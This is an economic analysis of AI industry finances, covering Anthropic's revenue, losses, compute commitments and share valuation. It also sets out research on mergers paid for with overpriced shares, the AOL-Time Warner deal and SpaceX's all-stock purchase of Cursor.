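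Sales would have to more than triple to cover the 2026 investment, which is plausible for an industry growing this fast. They would have to grow about 17-fold within five years to support continued spending at the same rate. Reaching that level depends on how long growth like Anthropic's lasts and how much of the revenue the developers and cloud companies can keep.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

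Anthropic is the best test because it sells little besides AI and had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and more than that in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has slowed, however, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but Anthropic expects growth to slow further, possibly by a lot.

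Commentators disagree about whether the company makes money. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, calls it "nowhere near profitable", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it profitable. They are looking at different lines of the same accounts:

- **Net loss:** Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. Most of this came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $1 billion note converts into shares that are now worth $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss although it pays out no cash.
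- **Operating result:** Before such items, Anthropic lost $1.7 billion in the first quarter, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third.
- **Adjusted profit:** Without pay in shares and charges for matching employees' donations, it made about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third.
- **Cash flow:** Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, after using up $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

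The operating result is the best guide to the business. The loss on the notes grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, so it would be odd to treat it as a sign of weak sales. Other shareholders will have to share future profits with the lenders, but a full share count already allows for that. The adjusted profit overstates earnings because it excludes the shares paid to employees, which also leave less for existing owners. Judged by the operating result, Anthropic was close to breaking even, which is unusual for a company growing so quickly.

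Computing costs explain much of Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying it bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short contracts, which cost "significantly more" than long ones. If long contracts were a third cheaper, they would have saved about $1.7 billion and turned the loss into a profit. The other main cause was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation.

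### Anthropic's promises to buy computing power

To replace that expensive capacity, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. They include $121 billion for Google's cloud service and about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google-designed chips through the chip company Broadcom.

Anthropic's computing commitments total about 13 times its annualized revenue, but the payments are spread over as long as two decades. The Broadcom leases alone would cost about $32 billion a year if spread evenly, nearly half of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic kept spending 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need almost $1.9 trillion in revenue over the life of the contracts to pay for everything it has promised to buy. Over ten years, that would average $187 billion a year, nearly three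 times the present rate.

Until now, other companies have carried most of the risk of building computing capacity for Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still held about $131 billion, so its losses had used up very little of its investors' money. Anthropic's computing commitments move much of that risk onto the company. It will have locked in good prices if computing becomes scarce, but if there is a glut, its rivals will be able to rent the same capacity for less.

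OpenAI's $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover a bad year or two, but only about a sixth of its commitments. The cloud companies are also exposed, because their customers may be unable to pay for what they have contracted to buy. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle would cost $60 billion a year if spread over five years, which is more than OpenAI's current revenue. When reports of OpenAI's flat sales appeared on December 4, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years.

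Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also tells investors that profit is not the company's only goal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore cannot force Anthropic to put their returns first, for instance if it decides to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

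### The price of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 19 listing, at $83 a share (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). It was also raising $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). All three sell computing power or chips, so part of that money may return to them as revenue.

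Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 five days after the listing, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They then rose by almost half in nine days, closing at $121.04 on December 3 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*).

Press reports gave very different values for Anthropic. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the value at $1.3 trillion at the first-day closing price of about $97, which implies 13.4 billion shares. *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion at a price of $122.14, which implies about 18 billion shares. The lower count fits the shares already issued, while the higher count fits a total that includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees.

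The table gives the company's value on both counts and, in brackets, its ratio to annualized third-quarter revenue.

| Price per share | Issued shares only (13.4 billion) | All potential shares (18 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, offer | $1.11tn (16 times sales) | $1.49tn (22 times) |
| $111.50, opening on November 19 | $1.49tn (22 times) | $2.01tn (30 times) |
| $97.17, close on November 19 | $1.30tn (19 times) | $1.75tn (26 times) |
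| $81.91, close on November 24 | $1.10tn (16 times) | $1.47tn (22 times) |
| $121.04, close on December 3 | $1.62tn (24 times) | $2.18tn (32 times) |

The full share count is better for judging the price because everyone with a right to shares will have a claim on future profits. It may be slightly too high if employees have to pay for some of their shares. Using actual sales over the past 12 months (about $35 billion) instead of annualized revenue would nearly double the ratios.

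Suppose an investor who bought at $121.04 wants to earn 10% a year for ten years and receives no dividends. Assuming the company issued no more shares, it would have to be worth about $5.7 trillion in 2036. If the shares then traded at 25 times profit and the company kept 30% of its revenue as profit, as today's technology giants do, it would need revenue of about $750 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 27% a year from the third-quarter rate. Anthropic is now growing much faster than that, but very few companies have kept up 27% growth for a decade from such a large base.

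At the other extreme, the research firm New Constructs estimated in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reports. That is about twice its annualized revenue and one-fifteenth of its value on December 3. An estimate that low makes sense only if competition soon stops Anthropic's growth or takes most of its profit.

Swings in the share price are weak evidence of which estimate is better. The shares rose by almost half before the next quarter ended, so Anthropic had no new quarterly results to report. The offering covered only about 7% of the issued shares, and a small group of buyers can move a share price when few shares are for sale. Index funds will soon add to demand regardless of price, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on December 21 and funds that track the index hold more than $800 billion.

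### What developers can charge

A developer cannot charge what its model is worth to a customer if a rival offers something almost as good. Suppose the best model saves a customer $100 on a task, while a cheaper model saves $90 and costs $1. The customer gains $89 by using the cheaper model, so the developer of the best one can charge at most $11. If the cheaper model improves until it saves $97, that limit drops to $4, although the best model is as useful as before. In general,

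highest possible price = rival's price + extra value of the better model

If the cheaper model cannot do the task at all, the developer can charge close to $100. Revenue therefore depends on the developer's lead over its rivals, and AI can become more useful while its makers earn less from each task.

Krugman and Baker argue that competition from cheap open-weight models will keep developers from collecting the gains from AI. Anthropic's results count against the strong form of this argument. Its revenue was 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, even though customers could already choose models that cost about 1% as much. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over 12 months, and customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Those buyers evidently got much more value from the better models.

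Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so greater use added about ten times as much revenue as lower prices removed. The $600 million is 3.4% of the revenue Anthropic would otherwise have earned. If prices fell at that rate every quarter, they would fall by about 13% a year. The $600 million figure excludes revenue lost when customers move simple tasks to a cheaper model.

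Customers also seem willing to switch when a rival pulls ahead. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers disliking several of its models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. OpenAI's own revenue then barely changed between late September and the end of November, after a muted response to GPT-6.2, and was nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. A lead in model quality brings in a lot of money, but it may last only months, while the computing contracts last for years.

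Rising spending by existing customers is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because a customer can spend nine times as much with Anthropic, send even more work to OpenAI, and move all of that work to a third company next year. A cloud company that rents computing power to all three is less exposed to such changes than any one developer.

The shortage of computing power currently helps the owners of data centers most. Anthropic had to pay them a premium for short contracts, and CoreWeave could rent out old chips again at close to the original price. The shortage also protects AI developers, because a rival with a cheap model cannot take many customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. Both advantages will shrink as new data centers open, so the investment the industry needs to meet demand will also make it harder to earn the revenue in the first table.

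### Whether productivity gains are large enough

Companies can keep paying for AI only if it saves or earns them more than it costs. The company studies give modest evidence that it does. Babina and colleagues, for example, found a productivity gain of about 1 percentage point a year. The US economy as a whole does not yet show a clear acceleration.

The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year. By a rough calculation, if AI raised productivity across the whole economy by an extra 1 percentage point a year, yearly output would be about $1.6 trillion higher after five years. That is less than the $2 trillion of sales needed by then if the cloud companies keep investing at the 2026 rate. With Goldman Sachs' assumption of 1.5 points, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion, and AI companies would have to collect about 80% of it to reach $2 trillion.

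Foreign customers would ease the problem, because US companies sell AI all over the world. The problem would also ease over time. After ten years at 1.5 points, the gain would be about $5.1 trillion, and $2 trillion of sales would equal about two-fifths of it, which is still a large share for the suppliers of a technology to keep. Productivity statistics also miss some benefits, such as better free services, but those are a poor source of revenue because users don't pay for them.

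The gains that stay with companies using AI may not reach their shareholders either. For example, if AI cut a law firm's cost of preparing a contract from $1,000 to $600, the first firm to use it could keep charging $1,000 and earn an extra $400. Once its rivals used AI too, firms would cut their fees to compete for clients, and most of the $400 would go to the clients. This would help explain why executives report productivity gains that are hard to find in profits.

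### How railroads and telecom networks repaid their investors

Railroads and fiber-optic networks became essential, yet many of their investors lost money. After the financial panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of all US track were under outside management appointed by courts because they could not pay their debts. The trains kept running, and farmers and factories still benefited from cheap transport.

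In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber than customers needed. Global Crossing, which built an international network, went bankrupt in 2002 after listing assets of more than $22 billion. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. An owner who buys a network for a small fraction of what it cost to build can earn a good return at prices that would have ruined the builder. Internet companies and their users benefited from the cheap capacity for years.

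AI investment looks safer than the fiber and railroad booms in some ways and riskier in others. Demand for computing power exceeded supply in 2026, whereas much of the new fiber had no users. Anthropic's customers were already paying $17 billion a quarter, and the largest cloud companies could draw on profits from other businesses. But fiber and railroad track last for decades, so owners who survived a glut could wait for demand to catch up, while an AI chip that sits idle for two years loses much of its useful life. If demand arrives late, the buildings and power connections will still be valuable, but their owners will have to replace many of the chips.

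## What economists know about mergers in overpriced markets

If a company's shares are overpriced, it can reduce its existing shareholders' eventual loss by using new shares to buy another business before the price falls. Shleifer and Vishny (2003) built a theory of mergers on this idea in *Stock market driven acquisitions*. They assume that investors misprice some companies and that managers know it, then work out who gains when one company buys another.

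### Paying with overpriced shares

Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at $2 but are worth only $1. It pays $40 for a smaller company worth $30 by issuing 20 new shares. The two companies together are worth $130, or about $1.08 for each of the 120 shares. The buyer's original owners gain about 8 cents a share, although their company paid $10 too much.

| What the buyer does | Shares | True value of the company | True value per share |
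|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $100 | $1.00 |
| Buys with $40 of new shares | 120 | $130 | $1.08 |
| Buys with $40 of its own cash | 100 | $90 | $0.90 |
| Sells 20 new shares for $40 and keeps the cash | 120 | $140 | $1.17 |

For the general case, let the buyer have N shares, each priced at p but worth v, and let it pay a price P in shares for a company worth T. It issues P/p new shares, so each share is then worth

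(Nv + T)/(N + P/p)

This is more than v whenever

P/T < p/v

The buyer's owners therefore gain as long as their company overpays by a smaller percentage than its own shares are overpriced. In the example, the buyer's shares trade at twice their value, so it could pay up to $60 for the $30 company without its owners losing anything.

The sellers lose $8.33, because they gave up a company worth $30 for 20 shares worth $21.67. The buyer's owners gain the same amount. Shleifer and Vishny deliberately assume that mergers create no real savings or extra sales, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

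The buyer's share price may still fall when it announces the deal. If investors value the smaller company at $30 and expect no benefit from combining the two, the combined company's market value is $230, or $1.92 a share. When the overpricing later disappears, the price drops to $1.08. Shareholders have lost 46% since before the announcement and may blame the merger, but without it they would have lost 50%.

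Investors may also believe the merger will bring large benefits. If they value the smaller company as generously as they value the buyer, at $2 for each $1 of true value, the share price rises to $2.17. Shleifer and Vishny think a persuasive story about the benefits helps such deals happen, even if bankers invented it.

As the table shows, selling shares and keeping the cash would be better still. Shleifer and Vishny reply that investors may take such a sale as a sign that managers think the price is too high. An acquisition also adds to the company's growth, which helps justify the high price.

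### Why sellers accept overpriced shares

A seller who wants to cash out may not care what the buyer's shares will be worth in five years. In the example, the sellers receive shares with a market value of about $38 for a company worth $30, so they profit if they sell quickly. Shleifer and Vishny mention the owners of family firms who sold to conglomerates in the 1960s and the entrepreneurs who sold to Cisco and Intel in the 1990s. Managers of the company being sold may also agree because the buyer offers them a senior job, a severance payment or earlier access to their share options.

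Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan (2004), in *Market Valuation and Merger Waves*, explain how even careful sellers who don't want to cash out can accept too little for their companies. Managers know whether investors have overpriced their own company, but not how much of the mispricing is market-wide.

Suppose a company has a market value of $40 million, but its managers know it is worth 20% less, or $32 million. A buyer offers its own shares, which have a market value of $44 million. The managers guess that about half of the error in their own price is common to the whole market, so they take 10% off the offer. They take off another 10% because they suspect that investors also overvalue this buyer in particular. That leaves $35.6 million, which is more than their company is worth, so they accept. If the whole 20% error was common to the market, the offer was worth only $31.7 million, and the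 managers mistook the rest of that error for real gains from the merger.

These sellers are right on average, because in underpriced markets they make the opposite mistake and turn down good offers. But their errors lead to more mergers when the whole market is overpriced. Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan report that payment in shares made up 24% of the total value of deals in 1990 and 68% in 1998. In their model, a wave of mergers can last until people see how little the early deals achieved.

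### How highly priced the buyers were

*Valuation waves and merger activity* (Rhodes-Kropf, Robinson and Viswanathan, 2005) tested both theories on US mergers between listed companies from 1978 to 2001, involving 4,325 buyers and 4,025 sellers. The paper estimated how investors in each industry and year priced companies with a given book value, profit and debt. It used these estimates to split the ratio of a company's market value to its book value into three parts.

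Take a company with a book value of $100 million and a market value of $300 million. If similar companies that year would be priced at $200 million, and at $160 million by the industry's long-run standards, the split is

300/100 = (300/200) × (200/160) × (160/100)

The ratio 300/200 measures how expensive the company is compared with its peers, 200/160 measures how expensive the industry is compared with its own history, and 160/100 compares the company's long-run value with its book value. The table converts the study's averages for the two pricing errors into percentages.

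| Companies | Price relative to similar companies that year | Industry's price relative to its long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers paying in shares | +55% | +19% |
| Sellers paid in shares | +5% | +13% |
| Buyers paying in cash | +34% | +15% |
| Sellers paid in cash | −8% | +6% |
| Companies not in a merger | −1% | +3% |

Buyers that paid in shares were the most overpriced group, and the companies they bought were also overpriced, but much less so. If the estimates are right, the average buyer's shareholders gained from the exchange as long as the buyer paid a premium of less than about 55% over the seller's market price.

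Mispricing explained only about 15% of the variation in merger activity across industries, but it did more to explain who the buyers were. During merger waves, the most overpriced fifth of bidders accounted for as much as 65% of merger activity.

Like other tests of whether prices are too high, these estimates can make a company look overpriced when it has excellent prospects that do not yet appear in its accounts. Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues doubt that this fully explains their results, because the sellers had higher long-run value relative to book value than the buyers, whose share prices were temporarily high.

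### Losses when companies announced deals

Economists usually cite the late 1990s as evidence that high share prices lead to bad mergers. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003) added up the changes in buyers' market value over the three days around each merger announcement. Shareholders of buying companies lost $240 billion from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in all of the 1980s.

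Of the 4,136 acquisitions, 87 accounted for the entire net loss. Each of the 87 cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion, for a total of $397 billion, while shareholders gained a combined $157 billion from the remaining deals. The companies that made the 87 deals had very highly priced shares, which did badly afterward.

The mergers themselves may have destroyed only part of the $240 billion. In the 87 deals, the buyers' shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar spent. A buyer that got nothing for its money would lose only $1 per dollar, unless the purchase also damaged its existing business. Moeller and colleagues conclude that part of the loss came from investors lowering their estimate of what the buyer itself was worth. One would expect this if a company's decision to pay in shares made investors suspect that the shares were overpriced.

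Newer research casts more doubt on such figures. *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, 2026) summarizes a study, by Ben-David and three co-authors, of more than 47,000 acquisitions announced between 1980 and 2018. The first reaction of the buyer's share price did not predict later write-downs, changes in profitability or whether the companies completed the deal. In dollars, the reaction varied 6 to 13 times more with the size of the buyer than with the size of the deal. For example, around the time Microsoft bought the security company CyberX for $160 million, its shares rose 2.25%. That increased Microsoft's market value by $33.5 billion, far more than the purchase could plausibly explain.

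A simple model based on facts known at the time, such as the form of payment and the companies' relative size, predicted results. Deals can therefore be good or bad in ways that investors could have foreseen, but the $240 billion figure is a poor measure of how bad the deals from 1998 to 2001 were.

### Comparing buyers with companies that did not buy

If overpriced companies buy others because they expect their own shares to fall, poor returns after a merger do not prove that it was a mistake. Researchers need to know how the buyer would have done without the merger, so Savor and Lu (2009), in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, compared companies that completed a purchase with companies whose bids failed. Their sample from 1978 to 2003 has 1,050 completed and 187 failed bids in shares, and 723 completed and 168 failed bids in cash.

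A bid may fail because the buyer's shares have already started to fall, which would make failure look costly even if the merger would have added no value. Savor and Lu therefore read press reports on every failed bid. For their main test, they kept only friendly bids that failed for reasons unrelated to the buyer's share price, such as a regulator's objection, a rival offer or bad news about the target.

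After one year, the companies that had failed to complete an acquisition paid for in shares trailed those that had succeeded by 13.6 percentage points. The gap grew to 22.2 points after two years and 31.2 after three. Failed cash bidders did not fall behind, which suggests that the gap came from being left with overpriced shares rather than from losing a useful partner.

The 31-point gap is large compared with the 8% gain in the worked example, but it includes any real benefits of the completed mergers. Savor and Lu also estimated how much a failed bidder would have gained if it had simply combined with a company like its target. That estimate, at most 11.8 points over three years, is a better measure of what the exchange of shares was worth.

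Fu, Lin and Officer (2013), in *Acquisitions driven by stock overvaluation*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different comparison. They started with 1,319 acquisitions paid for in shares and 671 paid for in cash between 1985 and 2006, and selected those in which the buyer was most overpriced relative to the seller. They matched each buyer with a company in the same industry that was similarly expensive but made no acquisition.

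The buyers' shares did worse than those of the matched companies over the next five years, and the buyers became less profitable. They had paid unusually high premiums, which cancelled out the advantage of their expensive shares. Their chief executives, however, received large new grants of shares and options. Akbulut (2013), in *Do Overvaluation-Driven Stock Acquisitions Really Benefit Acquirer Shareholders?*, used managers' trades in their own companies' shares to identify overpriced buyers and also found that these buyers did worse than similar companies that bought nothing.

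Fu and colleagues object that completing a bid and failing to complete it may both be worse than never bidding. That criticism is fair, but their own comparison with matched companies has a problem too. Managers may buy because they know their business is about to weaken, while the managers of the matched company have no such worry. *Overvaluation, Diminishing Profitability, and Acquisitions*, by Kim, Lee and Officer, finds evidence for this motive and concludes that the purchases help shareholders. Officer also co-wrote the study by Fu and colleagues. *The Benefits of Overvaluation*, a 2020 study by Vagenas-Nanos, isolates the effect of mispricing in another way and also supports Shleifer and Vishny.

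The evidence is inconclusive on whether companies with overpriced shares benefit their shareholders, on average, by acquiring other companies. This is consistent with the formula, because a buyer can lose the advantage of its overpriced shares by paying too high a premium or running the acquired business badly.

### The accounting change of 2001

An accounting rule may also help explain why high prices were associated with payment in shares in the 1990s. A company that buys another normally records goodwill, the amount by which the price exceeds the fair value of the acquired company's identifiable assets minus its debts. Until 2001, US companies had to deduct part of this goodwill from their profits each year. They could avoid the deductions by "pooling" the two companies' accounts, but only if they paid entirely in shares. A higher price meant more goodwill, so buyers paying high prices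 had more reason to pay in shares.

Some companies paid a lot for this cosmetic benefit. When the telephone company AT&T bought the computer maker NCR in 1991, it paid as much as $500 million extra to qualify for pooling. Pooling raised AT&T's reported profit per share by 17% but did not change its cash flow.

In *Stock market driven acquisitions?*, de Bodt, Cousin and Officer (2018) repeated the earlier tests with data from before and after the US abolished pooling in June 2001. The proportion of deals paid entirely in shares fell from 49% to 21%. From 2002 to 2016, overpriced buyers were no more likely than others to pay entirely in shares. Even in the earlier period, a buyer's high price relative to similar companies predicted payment in shares only in deals that used pooling. In the published version, de Bodt and colleagues (2024) call the link between mispricing and the form of payment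 "spurious".

Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2013), in *Are stock-financed takeovers opportunistic?*, also tested whether buyers tend to pay in shares when those shares are overpriced, using 4,919 bids from 1980 to 2008. Mutual funds sometimes have to buy or sell many shares because their investors add or withdraw money, which moves prices for reasons unrelated to the companies. When such trades pushed up a buyer's price, the buyer became less likely to pay entirely in shares. Payment in shares was more common when the two companies were near each other or in related industries, where the seller should be hardest to fool about the value of the buyer's shares.

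These findings weaken the claim that payment in shares is itself a sign of overpricing, especially for recent deals such as SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. They weaken the rest of the theory less. De Bodt and colleagues still found that overpriced companies were more likely to become buyers after 2001, and the arithmetic of the exchange doesn't depend on accounting rules. The price changes that Eckbo and colleagues study are also temporary, and managers may respond differently to a boom that lasts for years.

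### Other explanations of merger waves

Mergers also cluster for reasons unrelated to mispricing. A new technology or a change in regulation can make it efficient for many companies in an industry to combine at about the same time. The technology may also raise their share prices, so mergers and high prices could occur together even if investors valued every company correctly.

Harford (2005) added that companies need plentiful finance. When credit is tight, companies with good reasons to merge may be unable to pay for it, and when money becomes easy to raise, many of them merge at once. Harford's survey *Merger waves* (2024) concludes that most of the evidence supports this combination of industry change and available finance, though mispricing may also play some part.

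Some managers want to run a bigger company, or overestimate how well they would run another one. High share prices make acquisitions easier for these managers, because shareholders are content and the company can pay with new shares. Fu and colleagues found that chief executives received generous grants, which fits this explanation, but Kim and colleagues found no link between overpriced purchases and how companies pay their executives.

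Shleifer and Vishny's best evidence that industry change alone doesn't explain merger waves is that the waves took different forms. In the 1960s share prices were high, and conglomerates used their shares to buy businesses in unrelated industries. After a decade of poor returns, buyers in the 1980s often paid cash for cheap companies against their managers' wishes. In the 1990s prices were high again, and the proportion of acquisitions paid for entirely in shares rose from 32.9% to 57.8%. Industry change can explain why companies merged in each period, but it can't so easily explain why the form of payment followed share prices. Pooling was available in both the 1980s and the 1990s, so the accounting rule can't explain the difference between those decades either, though buyers had more goodwill to avoid when prices were high.

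Merger waves can also happen when share prices are not extreme. During the wave of the mid-2000s, US shares were much cheaper relative to past profits than in the late 1990s.

### AOL and Time Warner

The best-known example of a company using overpriced shares to buy another is the internet company America Online's merger with Time Warner, which owned magazines, cable networks and a film studio. The companies announced the merger in January 2000, about two months before the Nasdaq peaked. AOL's shares closed at $73.75 the day before the announcement. Savor and Lu report that AOL offered a premium of 48% and that its shares fell 17.5% in three days. Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan report that shares in the merged company cost $27.28 by March 11, 2002.

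The company then wrote off nearly as much as the merger had cost, which CBS News put at $106 billion. CNN/Money's *AOL takes $54B charge* (2002) reports that the first charge, of about $54 billion, exceeded the record of $50.1 billion that the network equipment maker JDS Uniphase had set the year before. A second charge of $45.5 billion followed at the end of 2002. CNN/Money (2003) attributes $33.5 billion of it to the America Online unit and $10.5 billion to cable.

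The merger was a disaster for Time Warner shareholders who kept their new shares. AOL's shareholders also lost heavily, but probably less than they would have lost without the merger, because they received about 55% of the combined company and AOL's own business was almost certainly worth less than 55% of the total. When Time Warner separated from AOL in 2009, investors valued AOL at less than $3 billion. Chuck Hill of the research firm First Call said in January 2003 that AOL had "used its highly inflated stock to purchase hard assets", CNN/Money reported.

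It is harder to show that AOL's managers deliberately paid with shares they thought were overpriced. Eckbo and colleagues point out that a high share price and payment in shares don't prove this, because the price also reflected hopes for the merger. AOL could hardly have raised $100 billion in cash, so it would have had to pay in shares even if its managers thought the price was fair.

AOL's accounts give the suspicion some support. Knowledge at Wharton reported that US authorities investigated whether the company had inflated its revenue. But AOL Time Warner's *Amendment #1 to Form 10-Q* corrected only $13 million of AOL's advertising and commerce revenue for the first quarter of 2001, a year after the companies agreed on the price.

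### Signs that separate the explanations

Outsiders cannot observe what managers believe about their company's shares, but they can check how well each explanation fits a deal.

| Sign | Overpriced shares | Change in the industry | Managers' ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of payment | Shares, even if the buyer has enough cash | Shares or cash | Whatever the company can raise |
| Buyer's valuation | High compared with similar companies and the seller | Any level | Often high, with weak oversight by the board |
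| Price against sales | Lower than the buyer's own ratio | In line with the seller's growth | High even for the seller's growth |
| Managers' dealings in the buyer's shares | Heavy selling before the deal | No clear pattern | Large new grants after the deal |
| Later write-downs | Likely | Less likely | Likely, along with falling profits |

Easy financing could accompany any of these motives. It is the most likely explanation for the timing of a merger wave if many buyers pay with borrowed cash while interest rates on company debt are low.

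The form of payment is informative mainly when the buyer had a choice. If a large company with plenty of cash pays in shares, outsiders have more reason to suspect that those shares are overpriced than if a young company with little cash and few assets to borrow against does the same.

The buyer's valuation matters relative to the seller's. If both companies are overpriced to the same degree, they can exchange shares fairly, and the buyer gains nothing from its high price.

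**The ratio of price to sales** allows a rough version of that comparison when neither company has much profit. Suppose the buyer in the worked example has sales of $5 and the seller has sales of $2. The buyer trades at 40 times its sales and pays 20 times the seller's sales, so its sales per share rise from 5 cents to 5.8 cents. That increase happens even if the seller's business never earns a profit, so the comparison is useful only if a dollar of sales has similar prospects at both companies.

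**Insider selling** is stronger evidence that shares are overpriced when several managers sell unusually large amounts shortly before a deal. Ordinary sales show little, because managers also sell to pay taxes or spread their risks. A lack of selling doesn't show that shares are fairly priced, because some managers cannot easily sell. Shleifer and Vishny expect such people, including founders with large stakes, to run the buying companies, because they benefit most from exchanging overpriced shares for a real business.

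**Write-downs** show that the acquired company is worth less than the recorded price, but not which shareholders lost. In the worked example, the buyer would record a purchase at $40 and later write off $10, even though the buyer's original shareholders gained. Write-downs can also take years. Ben-David and his co-authors counted those made up to five years after a deal, so some purchases made in 2026 may not lead to one until 2031.

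## SpaceX's purchase of Cursor compared with other AI acquisitions

On August 14, 2026, SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, using shares that had traded publicly for only two months. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) calls the deal one of the largest technology acquisitions ever. Like AOL in 2000, SpaceX was highly priced and used new shares to buy another business. But SpaceX had agreed on the price in April, before it listed its shares, and the contract protected Cursor's owners if those shares fell before the deal closed.

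### From the option to the closing

SpaceX entered the AI business on February 2, 2026, when it acquired xAI, another company controlled by Elon Musk. xAI develops the Grok models and owns the social network X. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its listing, shows that the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Few businesses had adopted its AI products, according to Advisor Perspectives.

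Cursor had the business customers that xAI lacked. Launched in 2023, it helps software developers write and edit code with AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that investors valued its maker, Anysphere, at $29.3 billion in November 2025, and that 67% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, used Anysphere's tools by June 2026.

On April 21 SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Reuters. The prospectus describes two linked agreements. Under the first, SpaceX supplied computing power and the companies worked together on AI models. The second gave SpaceX a choice between buying Cursor and paying $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services under the computing agreement.

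If the purchase closed after the listing, Cursor's owners would receive $60 billion in SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before closing. Investors could read about both the purchase price and the likely dilution in the prospectus before buying shares.

SpaceX listed on June 12 at $135 a share, which valued it at about $1.77 trillion. It signed the merger agreement on June 16. Nusca (2026) reported that by the next day its shares cost more than $200 and its market value was $2.64 trillion. The shares then fell to close at $125.33 on August 4, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

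The purchase closed ten days later. Cursor's owners received rights to about 391 million SpaceX shares, according to the closing filing cited by Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. That was roughly 3% of the 13.18 billion shares outstanding in late July.

### Who bore the fall in SpaceX's share price

SpaceX bought Cursor in an all-stock deal that fixed the dollar value of the payment rather than the number of shares. In this kind of deal, the buyer issues more shares if its share price falls before closing. In a fixed-ratio deal, the number of shares stays the same, so a fall in the buyer's share price reduces the value the sellers receive.

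| Date | SpaceX share price | Shares needed to pay $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, listing | $135 | 444 million |
| June 16, merger agreement | about $192 | 312 million |
| August 4, just before second-quarter results | $125 | 479 million |
| August 5 to 13, the pricing period | about $129 | 465 million |

The last row is an estimate because the 391 million shares made up only part of the $60 billion price. The price also included awards that Cursor's employees had not yet earned or exercised, which SpaceX replaced with about 29 million stock units and 44 million options of its own. Adding these to the shares gives about 465 million, or $129 a share. The actual average was probably a little higher, because employees have to pay to exercise their options.

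The relevant increase is therefore from 312 million shares to about 465 million, or almost half. If SpaceX had promised a fixed 312 million shares in June, Cursor's owners and employees would have received only about $40 billion at the closing. Instead they received $60 billion, and the other $20 billion came from SpaceX's existing shareholders. Cursor's owners and employees ended up with 3.4% of the combined company instead of 2.3%.

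That extra dilution cost existing shareholders about 1.1% of the value of their shares. Someone who had bought at $200 in June lost far more from the fall in the share price. For someone who had bought at the listing price of $135, the dilution was close to what the prospectus implied, since $60 billion was 3.4% of SpaceX's value at that price. After the deal closed, Cursor's former owners bore any further losses on the shares they kept.

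These terms count somewhat against the idea that SpaceX's managers deliberately spent overpriced shares before the price fell. Managers with that aim would have preferred to fix the number of shares in June, when the price was near $200. But SpaceX had negotiated the terms in April, when its shares had no market price.

The June price was also less reliable than the August one because SpaceX sold only about 4% of its shares in the listing, and employees and other insiders could not sell theirs at first. The number of tradable shares was due to more than double on August 6, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Six of the seven days in the pricing period came after that change, so the $60 billion payment was based on a price set with more potential sellers in the market.

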